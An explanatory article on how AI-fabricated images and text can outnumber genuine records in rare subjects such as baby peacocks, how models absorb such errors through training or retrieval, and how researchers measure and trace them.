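# When fabricated material outnumbers genuine records in rare fields of knowledge, and what AI models learn from it

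## What does it mean for fakes to outnumber genuine records?

AI language models and image generators learn mostly from text and pictures on the web. For a common subject, such as dogs, the web holds millions of genuine documents, and a few hundred false ones hardly matter. For the chicks of an unfamiliar bird, a very rare disease or a minor medieval war, there may be only a few dozen genuine documents, so the same few hundred false ones would outnumber them. A model that learns from the web, or looks things up there, can then repeat the false version. Press reports on the problem often use peacock chicks as their example.

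In October 2024 a user of X posted a screenshot of Google's image results for "baby peacock". Only four of the fifteen pictures were real, and the other eleven came from AI image generators, according to PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy*. The fakes showed a tiny bird with blue feathers, a crest and large eyes. Real chicks are a mottled brown at about two months, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, which cited the website of a botanic garden in Los Angeles. They grow a crest after about a month, and the males start to take on their adult colours only in their second year, according to the news site InspireMore. A palm-sized blue chick therefore combines stages of life more than a year apart.

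The people who made these pictures were not always trying to deceive. Snopes traced one picture of a blue chick, which had circulated on social media since at least April 2023, to Adobe's stock image library, where it was labeled as AI-generated. PetaPixel traced a video that its maker had clearly marked as AI. Another user reposted it as real in September 2024, and the picture then appeared in Google's results.

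The count of four in fifteen comes from one user's screenshot, whose pictures someone sorted by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted deliberately difficult pictures into real and AI-generated, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A blue peachick is much easier to spot than a well-made portrait, but a fake brown one could have been counted among the four genuine pictures. There is better evidence that fakes were common in the results than there is for the exact ratio. PetaPixel repeated the search and found several, and *AI-Generated Images In Search* (Carpineti, 2024) reports finding them on both Google and Bing on 8 October. By then, some of the fakes on Google led to articles debunking them.

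It is less clear what the same search returns today, and nobody appears to have published a new count in 2026. Early in 2025 some website owners suspected that Google had begun to rank AI images lower, because their traffic from image search had dropped. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Image Search Down Ranking AI Images?* (2025) reported this suspicion without confirmation from Google, and added that the site's own AI images had lost no traffic. In July 2025 the search engine DuckDuckGo introduced a filter for AI images and demonstrated it with a search for "baby peacock". Engadget's *DuckDuckGo now allows you to filter out AI images in search results* noted that Google had dealt with the problem "somewhat". Google has meanwhile moved towards generating images itself. In *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, Kellett (2026) announced image generation inside AI Overviews,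 the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026) reported that Google halted a small test of such images a month later.

### Learning from a corpus and looking things up

These reports all concern what search engines displayed, and none tested what an AI model had learned. Fakes can reach a model's answers through training or retrieval, which work quite differently.

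A training corpus is the collection of documents or images from which a model learns. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that learning. A language model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and computes a probability for every word that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the word that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Most image generators learn from captioned pictures. The program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to recover the picture using the caption as a guide.

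No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or a photograph real. What counts is how often things occur, and in what company. Suppose a corpus contains fifteen sentences that begin "A baby peacock is", of which eleven continue with "blue" and four with "brown". Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "blue". Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came, so the average penalty is

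−(11/15) log *q* − (4/15) log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* = 11/15, or 73%. An ideal learner with nothing else to go on would reproduce the proportions of its corpus. If it then always gave its most probable answer, it would answer "blue" every time, and a 73% majority among the documents would become 100% of the answers. Real models depart from this ideal in both directions. They may barely retain something that they met fifteen times, and they also pick up clues from the surrounding text, so that a poultry manual and a social media post need not have the same effect.

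In retrieval, a search program looks up documents when a question is asked, and the model writes its answer from them without any change to its parameters. If a website deletes a false page, the next answer can improve, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model until its developers retrain it. But retrieval usually draws on a handful of documents, so a few highly ranked fakes are enough to make up the whole set.

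Retrieval is now an ordinary part of web search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google produced an AI Overview for 51.5% of queries in the test set that best represented real users. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, estimated that about 16% of the sources they cited were AI-generated. Only 2.9% of these AI-generated sources came from the 25 most-cited domains, and the rest came from less-cited sites. Answers on obscure subjects probably have to draw on less-cited sites more often, though the audit did not sort its results by how obscure the question was.

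Retrieval can also make image generators more accurate. In *Gen-Searcher* (2026), Google's generator Nano Banana Pro got fine visual details wrong without reference pictures, and did better when a search agent, a program that carries out web searches on its own, supplied them. Another generator, Qwen-Image, sometimes drew the subject wrongly even with correct reference material. The gain depends on the references being genuine, which is hard to check in ordinary use. In the tests for *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), an AI judge compared the pictures an agent had found with a known correct one, and passed the set if at least one would let the generator draw the subject properly, but someone at home who asks for a picture of a baby peacock has no correct picture to compare with.

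### The local fake share

A few terms make it possible to count. A *genuine record* is a text, image, sound or video that goes back to a real observation, patient, event or speaker. A *fabricated depiction* presents as real something that nobody ever observed, whether a person or an AI made it, and whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A *rare domain* is a subject on which few genuine records exist online, so that a few hundred documents can change the balance. If a subject has *g* genuine and *f* fabricated documents, its *local fake share* is

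*f* / (*f* + *g*).

Fakes outnumber genuine records when *f* is larger than *g*, which means the share of fakes is above 50%. In the screenshot, that share is 11/(11 + 4), or 73%. The other rows below are invented to show how much the share depends on *g*.

| Subject | Genuine (*g*) | Fabricated (*f*) | Local fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Baby peacock", one screenshot | 4 | 11 | 73% |
| A rare disease (invented figures) | 200 | 300 | 60% |
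| A popular dog breed (invented figures) | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% |

To bring the dog breed up to 73%, somebody would have to add 2.75 million fakes.

A figure for the whole web reveals almost nothing about any one subject. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages. Suppose, for illustration, that all 1,000 of those pages were fabricated, and that 15 of the 10,000 were about peachicks, 11 of them fake. The other 9,985 pages would then include 989 fakes, or 9.9%. Including a subject that is 73% fake would raise the overall share by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the web-wide share weights each subject by its number of documents, and a rare subject by definition has very few.

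The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them shows only what is arithmetically possible. Bestvater and colleagues counted text by its likely author, and plenty of AI-written text is accurate. The screenshot showed the pictures that Google ranked highest for "baby peacock", not a random sample of peachick pictures. People who keep peafowl may well label their photographs "peachick", so a search for "baby peacock" would miss them. Genuine records can therefore be plentiful overall but scarce under the name that most people use.

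### Invented, altered and copied

Some fabrications, such as the blue chick, have no original. Menzie (2024), in *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, made another on purpose by giving Photoshop a photograph of a Common Sandpiper and asking for a wading bird with a crest. The result matched no real species, but its feathers were roughly in the right places, and Menzie suspected that many birders would accept it in a field guide to a region they had never visited.

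Other fabrications are genuine records altered to show something else. Menzie had Photoshop remove a rock that hid the lower half of a Black Redstart. The software filled the gap with a convincing bird whose undertail lacked the red it should have had, so someone studying this feature might suspect a local population or an unknown subspecies. When Menzie asked it to complete the cropped wing of a European Honey-buzzard, one of the three versions had an extra primary feather, which made the wing look more like that of a Crested Honey-buzzard. Menzie also took about fifteen seconds to move a photographed Red-footed Booby from the sea off Australia to the White Cliffs of Dover. The bird was real, but the false location could mislead anyone who records where birds occur. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* describes such enhanced photographs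 as a growing source of false sightings.

Anyone who repeats a falsehood in good faith adds another false document without fabricating anything. Particle's *The creatures born from code* recounts an example from long before AI, the Charlton brimstone, a butterfly that came to the collector Petiver. Somebody had painted markings on a common brimstone, and Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological classification, gave the error a far wider readership by including the butterfly in a book. The Danish insect specialist Johann Christian Fabricius later inspected the specimen and discovered that the markings were painted. On the web, copying probably raises *f* faster than anything else, since a repost takes a second. A thousand reposts of one blue chick count as one document if a model's developers remove duplicates before training, and as a thousand if they don't.

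### Cases that strain the definition

Whether an image is a fabricated depiction depends on how a particular copy is presented. The blue chick in Adobe's library was not one, because it was labelled as artwork and so did not present its subject as real. The same file became one when somebody posted it without the label as "a baby peacock". A label within the picture itself would survive copying better, but *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024) found an AI watermark on only 1.5% of the realistic AI images it sampled from Instagram and 0.8% of those from Twitter. Copying can also separate a picture from an article that debunks it. A reader of Snopes learns that the chick is fake, but a program that collects the picture without the text adds another unlabelled copy to its corpus.

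An accurate AI-made diagram of a peachick is neither a genuine record nor a fabricated depiction, because it does not record a single observation or claim to. It therefore belongs outside both *f* and *g*. AI images are not always accurate, however. The Star's *Why scientists are worried about AI-generated photos of animals* (2025) compares a photograph of a damselfly, the Beautiful Demoiselle, with an AI imitation that got the legs, the wings and the length of the antennae wrong. An AI-made "photograph" of a correctly brown chick is a fabricated depiction, because no such bird stood before a camera, but a model could still learn the right colour from it. The local fake share counts documents of false origin, which usually but not always contain false content.

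Suppose a film crew releases a tame owl next to a captive mouse and presents the kill as a hunt in the wild. The film is a genuine record of what an owl looks like but a fabricated depiction of how wild owls hunt. Because the same document can count towards *g* on one subject and *f* on another, a local fake share means little without a precisely stated subject.

A synthetic medical image made for research, such as an artificial scan of a rare tumour, is harmless by this definition as long as its description identifies it as artificial. If somebody copies it into a general image collection without that description, it appears to be a scan of a real patient. The makers of such images usually have good reasons and keep good records, and the risk lies almost entirely in later copying.

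### What can go wrong in the model

People who worry about fakes in training data often fail to distinguish three kinds of damage. Someone might ask an image generator for a hundred pictures of peachicks at various ages.

If the model never learned what a peachick looks like, the hundred pictures will show assorted generic chicks, some yellow, some grey. This can happen without any fakes, because four genuine photographs in a corpus of billions may be too few for the model to learn from. The model needs more genuine records, or more training on the few that exist. Removing every fake from the corpus would not help it much.

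If the model learned something false, most of the hundred birds will be blue in the same way. This is the error that a high local share of fakes most directly risks causing, and the one that removing fakes could prevent. It is also harder for a user to notice, because consistent answers look like knowledge.

The model may also have learned accurate information but lost its variety. All hundred chicks are brown, but they have the same age and pose, and none has grown its crest. Each picture is correct, but someone who saw only these pictures would get a poor idea of how peachicks develop. Accurate training material can produce this result if it is too uniform. Bestvater and colleagues point to a mild version in prose, where models overuse the dashes common in journalism and academic writing without making any sentence false. Researchers use the term model collapse for a loss of variety and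 accuracy in models that learn from the output of earlier models, so it covers some of the second kind of damage as well as the third.

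## What do studies of data origins show?

Some researchers sample web pages and estimate how many an AI wrote. Others start from a model's output and search for the documents it came from. Nobody appears to have used either method to publish a figure for the share of material on a particular subject that is fabricated, but the results show what such a measurement would need.

### How much of the web AI has written

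The finding that 10% of English-language pages show signs of AI authorship is part of a series covering January 2021 to July 2026. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large part of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text in training corpora. They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 snapshots, or 490,000 in all, and ran every page through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI made a text or image. The detector, Open Pangram, scores pages from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship.

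In the July 2026 sample, the share was 35% among pages published since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That figure is based only on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date in their code. Blogs and news sites probably date their pages more often than shops or clubs do, so the dated pages may not resemble the rest.

Signs of AI authorship varied widely by type of site. In the samples from early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found them on 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but on only 1% of .edu pages, which mostly belong to American universities, and 0.8% of .gov pages (five out of 669), which belong to American public bodies. The detector had already flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of .edu and .gov pages before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably make up a good part of both figures.

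A newer study of the same archive, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher overall share. It analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, and estimated that 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Both teams used Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimate for the detector's mistakes, whereas Pew reported the share of pages flagged. Roughly correcting Pew's figure for the rate at which Open Pangram missed AI text in benchmark tests raises it only from 10% to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and similar boilerplate, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, in which menus may dilute an AI-written article. Nobody has worked out how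 much each difference contributes, so the share of English pages with AI text could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

Visokay and colleagues also looked at where on the web AI text appears, which matters more for rare domains than the total amount. They ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. In the least-connected group, which contains 90% of all sites, it appeared on 27.5%. The two least-connected groups together accounted for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Their examples of such sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and a peafowl breeder's website would probably be similar. Genuine records of peachicks may therefore be mostly in the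 part of the web where AI text is spreading fastest. However, a breeder who uses a chatbot to write a sales page can still illustrate it with photographs of real chicks.

Hardly any measurements exist for small languages. Visokay and colleagues estimated 17% for pages with no English, but more than half of those pages were in languages they had no test data for, and the average is not very informative about a language whose Wikipedia is largely machine-translated.

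In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. For each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to collect 10,000 addresses newly recorded by the archive, with at most one per site. They kept the English pages and used a commercial version of Pangram to check the longest paragraph of each for AI text. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's figure for recent pages is also 35%, but it covers everything with a date from late 2022 to July 2026, so the exact match is partly a coincidence.

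The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that AI has written about half of new English articles since early 2025. The company took 55,400 pages from Common Crawl, averaged the results of three detectors, and counted an article as AI-written when most of its text was. This rule is stricter than Pew's and should lower the figure, but the choice of pages raises it. Graphite included only articles and listicles (articles in the form of a list) with a publication date and code identifying them as articles. That leaves out old pages, shops, forums and directories, and keeps the kind of text companies commission to attract search traffic. AI is a cheap substitute for the human writers of such text, who can charge hundreds of dollars per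 article.

Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, and it published its classifications without the web addresses, so outsiders cannot check the pages. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, about an earlier version of the study, reports that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so the data could be missing a good deal of human writing. Pew's figures and those of Visokay and colleagues have the same gap.

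| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
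| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | 50% |

The studies also differ on the trend. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes Graphite's result as a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. Both can be right, because if half of new articles are AI-written every year, the share on the web as a whole keeps rising as new pages accumulate.

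### Does more AI text mean more falsehoods?

Dolezal and colleagues found that the share of refuted claims on their sample of websites did not rise in months with more AI text. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid fact-checkers looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. The correlation between AI text and refuted claims was slightly negative, at −0.19, and could easily have arisen by chance. In a survey by the same researchers, however, 75% of American adults leaned towards agreeing that they encounter more false information as AI content spreads.

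This is the best available evidence on the question, and it contradicts the idea that AI-written pages are probably false. Much AI text consists of product descriptions, travel tips and summaries of widely known facts. Models usually get these right, and human writers make mistakes too.

The test was small, however, and could easily have missed a moderate rise in falsehoods. Each of the 50 fact-checkers received five articles, with some overlap, so together they covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With up to five claims per article, that is fewer than 40 claims a month. If 5% of them were false, the fact-checkers would find about two in a typical month, and one more or less would change the monthly rate by half.

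The finding is also a poor guide to rare domains, because only refuted claims counted as errors. Dolezal and colleagues told the fact-checkers to rely on established sources, such as major news organisations, governments and universities. Fact-checkers can use these to establish when the Second World War ended, but often not how many men fought in a minor medieval siege. They would probably mark an invented figure for the siege as impossible to settle and leave it out of the error rate. The finding therefore applies to claims that someone can check quickly, and rare subjects have fewer of those.

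Dolezal and colleagues did find that AI-written sites resembled one another more than other sites did. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the average similarity was 33% higher between two AI-written sites than between two other sites. True but repetitive text can still make a model's output less varied, as with the hundred accurate pictures of peachicks in the same pose.

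### How to measure a single subject

None of these percentages measures how much of the material in a particular field is fabricated, because the studies exclude images, group human-written hoaxes with genuine human writing, and don't sort pages by subject.

Sorting the existing samples by subject would not help much, because a random sample almost never contains a rare subject. Visokay and colleagues scored an average of 72,000 pages per snapshot, out of about 1.59 billion that met their criteria. Suppose that 1,000 of those 1.59 billion pages discussed peachicks. An evenly drawn sample of 72,000 would contain, on average,

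1,000 × 72,000 / 1,590,000,000 ≈ 0.05

of them, or one page in every twenty-two snapshots.

A study of one subject would have to collect everything about that subject. To study pictures of peachicks, a researcher would search the captions in a corpus for "baby peacock", "peachick", "peafowl chick" and the equivalents in other languages. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes a similar search on a larger scale. Researchers searched the captions in LAION, a public collection of web images, for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, an older collection sorted by hand.

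The researcher would then merge identical pictures but record how many copies each had, since not every developer removes duplicates. The next step, finding out where each picture came from, is slow. A detector can help decide which pictures to check first, but it cannot recognise a painted butterfly or a mislabelled photograph of another species. Someone who knows the birds would have to look at each picture and, where possible, trace it to a photographer or to the person who generated it. Pavão's test showed that judging by eye is not enough for realistic fakes.

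Some pictures will remain undecided, and an honest result has to include them. With *f* fabricated, *g* genuine and *u* undecided pictures, the local fake share lies between

*f* / (*f* + *g* + *u*) and (*f* + *u*) / (*f* + *g* + *u*).

If a collection of 200 pictures had 90 fakes, 70 genuine photographs and 40 undecided cases, fakes would make up between 45% and 65% of it, and the researcher could not say whether they were in the majority. The work is tedious, but one person could cover a subject with a few hundred documents in a few weeks. Repeating it on later snapshots would show whether the share of fakes is rising.

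No published audit appears to have counted the AI-made images in a collection of captioned pictures, either by subject or overall. Dolezal and colleagues, who studied only text, call for web-wide studies of images and other media. LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned pictures gathered through Common Crawl, would be the obvious place to begin. But it dates from 2022, and the blue chick that Snopes traced had circulated since at least April 2023, so an audit of LAION-5B would miss most of the pictures at issue. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data, so it is also hard to tell which current image generators still rely on LAION.

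### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Tracing starts with something a model wrote and works back to its source. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which appears in scientific papers, shows how far outsiders can get. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers published in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s. The pages were set in columns, and the digitising software read across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

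The same phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently for an unrelated reason. The Farsi word for "scanning", as in the common laboratory technique scanning electron microscopy, differs from the word for "vegetative" by a single dot. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that a Russian chemist had noticed it in one of them, and that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, suspected that the faulty scans had ended up in language models' training data.

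To test this, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models excerpts from the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, which OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had named as a source.

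That inference is reasonable but indirect. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data, so size could explain part of the difference. Nobody identified the pages in Common Crawl from which GPT-3 learned the phrase, since the archive holds millions of gigabytes and few researchers outside large companies can search all of it. GPT-3 had probably memorised the faulty text, but the test gave each model the passage in which the error occurs, so it did not measure how often a model would use the phrase when asked for help with a paper on another subject. AI cannot be the source of the phrase in the Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019, which came out before GPT-3.

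The case is an example of a *coherent error*, a falsehood that documents repeat in the same form. Errors that vary between documents tend to be harder for a model to learn, because no single version becomes common. The garbled version of these two passages from the 1950s may have been the only one online. If so, its local share was 100%, however few copies the corpus contained.

The phrase was relatively easy to trace because it is so odd that hardly anyone would write it independently. "Baby peacocks are blue" would be harder to trace because it uses ordinary words, and a model could produce it from captions on fake pictures, from a confused blog post, or by generalizing from adult peacocks to their young. The method also works only for errors that somebody has already spotted, as Freethink notes.

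### Searching the whole training corpus

Researchers with access to the corpus can look for the documents directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo language models and their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all 3.2 billion training documents in about four and a half seconds.

OLMoTrace relies on an index that lists every word position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. It can therefore find any phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole corpus. For every position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace looks up the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs word for word in the corpus. It then discards stretches that lie inside longer ones.

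Most matches are uninteresting, since phrases like "one of the most" are common. OLMoTrace therefore multiplies the frequencies of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each matching stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain unusual words. For an answer of average length (458 tokens), it keeps 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the user's question and the answer as a whole.

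A match proves that the exact words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the model to write them, as Liu and colleagues warn. If OLMo described a baby peacock as "bright blue with a tiny crest", the tool might find those words in an article that later identifies the picture as fake. Users would see this only if they opened the document, which the tool lets them do.

Finding no match proves even less, because a model can repeat a claim in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in computer code whose variables and functions the researchers had renamed. Each new name interrupted a match and left short fragments that many programs share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Paraphrasing probably breaks up matches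 in ordinary prose in a similar way.

### Testing attribution with invented articles

Tracing methods are hard to evaluate when nobody knows which documents are the right ones. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) avoids this problem with FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles that language models wrote about people, places and things that don't exist. The researchers continued training nine publicly available models on FakeWiki and asked each model questions whose answers it could have learned only from these articles. A tracing method receives the model's answer, and in some cases the question, and has to rank the documents most likely to support that answer.

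To make this harder, Li and colleagues added rewritten versions of each article, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which don't. An anti-document keeps the subject and much of the wording of the original but removes or alters the facts that answer the questions, so a method that only looks for similar text will wrongly identify it as a source. They also disguised some of the questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text.

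The best of eleven existing search methods placed a correct source among its top ten documents 37.3% of the time, averaged over all models and kinds of question. A new method, trained on examples with known sources to match answers to documents, did so 52.2% of the time. The collection searched held a few thousand articles with their variants, while OLMo's training corpus has 3.2 billion documents.

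FakeWiki can show that one method finds sources more reliably than another. It cannot show whether the model would have answered differently without a particular document, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate question. It also only partly resembles a rare domain, because each invented fact comes from one article, whereas a model's error about peachicks might come from three hundred captions that each contributed a little. A ranked list of ten documents could include several of those captions without indicating how many there were in total.

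### Training a model to name its sources

All these methods infer a source after training has finished. In their survey *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that such inferences are always probabilistic. The alternative, putting markers into the data or the model beforehand, gives more explicit answers but requires changing the data or the training.

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each dataset a tag. During training, the model sees every example in two forms, one as an ordinary question and answer, and the other with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The model learns to answer normally in everyday use and to add a dataset's tag when a developer puts the marker before a question.

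In tests on two models with about eight billion parameters each, and five datasets on subjects such as medical advice and invented authors, DebugLM's tag named the right dataset about 96% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the datasets differ so much in content and style that a separate small model identified the right one 98% of the time just by reading the answers. Mo and colleagues got better evidence from a harder test, in which they turned the questions from two datasets into multiple choice with single-letter answers. DebugLM still named the right dataset in most cases, while the methods that relied on the answer's text failed.

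The tag is a prediction, so it can be wrong. Even a correct tag shows only that the model has learned to associate an answer with a dataset, and doesn't identify a document. If all web pages shared one tag, a blue peachick would only be labelled "web". A developer could tag stock images or AI-generated text separately, but would first have to find out which documents those are, which is hard. Mo and colleagues got good results with a separate tag for each of 199 authors, but it is unknown whether the method works with millions of overlapping sources. Adding the method to a finished model requires further training, and somebody could train a model to give false tags.

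### Closed training data

Most widely used chatbots come from companies that do not publish their training data. Outsiders cannot run OLMoTrace on these models, because it needs the full corpus, or apply the methods tested on FakeWiki, which need a list of documents to choose from. Nor can they use DebugLM, which requires control over the training. They can only question successive versions of a model and compare the results with whatever the company has disclosed, as Snoswell and colleagues did. That team could connect the phrase to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named it as a source for GPT-3.

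AI companies can search their own training data. Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any language model whose provider has access to the full training data. A developer whose chatbot describes peachicks as blue could look for the documents the claim came from and count the genuine documents that contradict it.

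## What is happening to records of animals?

AI-made pictures of animals are common on social media, where they spread without being checked. Known fakes are much rarer in the databases where amateur naturalists record sightings and volunteers review each other's photographs. But biologists use these databases to work out where species live, and developers train identification apps on them, so even a few fakes can matter.

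### Invented behaviour on social media

In April 2026 a Facebook account called Animal Antics posted a black-and-white picture of an orangutan cradling leopard cubs, supposedly from "Station 7" of a conservation area in Malaysian Borneo. The news agency AFP identified it and dozens of similar pictures as fakes in a report that La Nación published as *Imágenes de animales salvajes creadas con IA suponen una amenaza* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *AI-generated wildlife images are endangering animals and people, experts warn* (2026) gives other examples, including an elephant climbing a tree to escape a flood in Myanmar and a pink dolphin leaping out of the water in the Philippines.

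There is no good figure for how common such pictures are. *从“双头虾”到一万张鸟类贴纸，“AI泔水”正在污染知识* (孔 and 王, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the video-editing company Kapwing checked 10,472 TikTok videos and classed 57.4% of those for children as "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content. The share for science and education was above 30%. The check covered only videos with popular hashtags, and the results don't separate animals from other subjects.

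In a 2025 paper in *Conservation Biology*, José Guerrero-Casado, a zoologist at the University of Córdoba in Spain, and colleagues concluded that the rapid spread of AI-made wildlife videos is a serious threat. Guerrero-Casado explained in a Q&A with The Wildlife Society that videos showing wild animals as affectionate pets could increase demand for them and contribute to the illegal trade. Videos of wolves killing livestock, or of large predators entering homes, could increase support for killing these species. Many imitate poor security-camera footage, which makes them more believable.

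The study is qualitative: it describes kinds of video and their likely effects, but does not measure how often people see the videos or what they do afterwards. Guerrero-Casado also told AFP about a woman who approached a snow leopard in China to photograph it and was attacked. The attack shows the danger of misjudging wild animals, but AFP did not connect the woman's behaviour to any fake picture.

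Fakes can also make people doubt genuine records. A camera belonging to the conservation group WWF filmed a tigress with five cubs in China, the first such record in the country. When WWF published the footage, people on social media asked whether AI had made it.

Invented behaviour is an extreme case of a rare domain for a model that learns from such material. The web has many genuine pictures of elephants but none of an elephant climbing a tree to escape a flood, so every picture of that subject is fake. People rarely publish photographs to show that elephants don't climb trees, so a model would have to reject the picture based on what it had learned about elephants in general. Labels could help, and Meta and TikTok require them on realistic AI content, but AFP found many posts without one, including some whose captions identified the picture as AI-made.

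### Counting fakes in the databases

On iNaturalist, people post photographs of plants and animals and help each other identify them. eBird collects lists of bird sightings, and the accompanying photographs and recordings go into an archive called the Macaulay Library. In July 2026 Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues warned in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that AI could contaminate such databases. They had found several hundred suspect images on iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and the Brazilian site WikiAves, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. Their article is a commentary based on examples, not a survey. Hawking (2026) notes in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* that they concede the extent of the problem is unclear because many fakes may go undetected.

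The best-known figure comes from iNaturalist. The Irish Examiner reported that users there have flagged about 1,400 of more than 610 million images for AI use, which is about one in 436,000. According to The Next Web, roughly 600 of the flags mark images as fully generated.

The true number is probably higher, because iNaturalist depends on its users to notice fakes. Anyone who suspects a picture is AI-generated can flag it, as iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* explains. The site then hides the picture and downgrades the observation to "casual". In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user says the flag is new, many people may not know about it, and it mostly catches bad fakes. Volunteers often confirm a familiar species without opening the full observation. The same user asked Google's Gemini to generate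 new pictures from two photographs, a sharp one of a moth and a slightly blurred one of a spider. Gemini reproduced even the blur and graininess, so poor image quality no longer suggests that a picture is real. A reverse image search often exposes stolen photographs, but it can't expose generated ones because they have no original online.

Some flags may also be wrong. Stolen photographs seem to be a much bigger problem than AI images. Users counted 422 pages of copyright flags and 12 pages of AI flags on iNaturalist over the same period.

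If users catch a share *c* of all AI images, and all their flags are correct, the real number is

1,400 / *c*.

If *c* is 10%, there would be 14,000 such images. If it is 1%, there would be 140,000, which is still only about 0.02% of the collection. The forum user suggested measuring *c* by uploading a limited number of fakes from test accounts, with iNaturalist's staff supervising, and counting how many the community caught. This would give a much better estimate than the flags alone, but it would mean deliberately putting fakes into the database.

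Fakes could matter a great deal if they were concentrated on a few species with little genuine material, though even the highest of these totals would be harmless if spread evenly. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) states that a species is added to the site's classifier, the program that suggests names for photographs, once it has around 100 photos and 60 observations. If 20 of those 100 photos were undetected fakes, a fifth of what the classifier learned from about that species would be false. A single false record can be enough to distort a map of where a species lives.

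### A North American blackbird in Brazil

Someone in central Brazil photographed an epaulet oriole, a common local bird that is mostly black with a patch of colour on the shoulder, and asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better". According to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*, the tool removed the oriole's yellow and added features of the red-winged blackbird, a North American species. The edited picture became iNaturalist's first record of a red-winged blackbird in that part of Brazil. The site hid the picture after somebody eventually noticed the mistake. Particle describes the edit as innocent.

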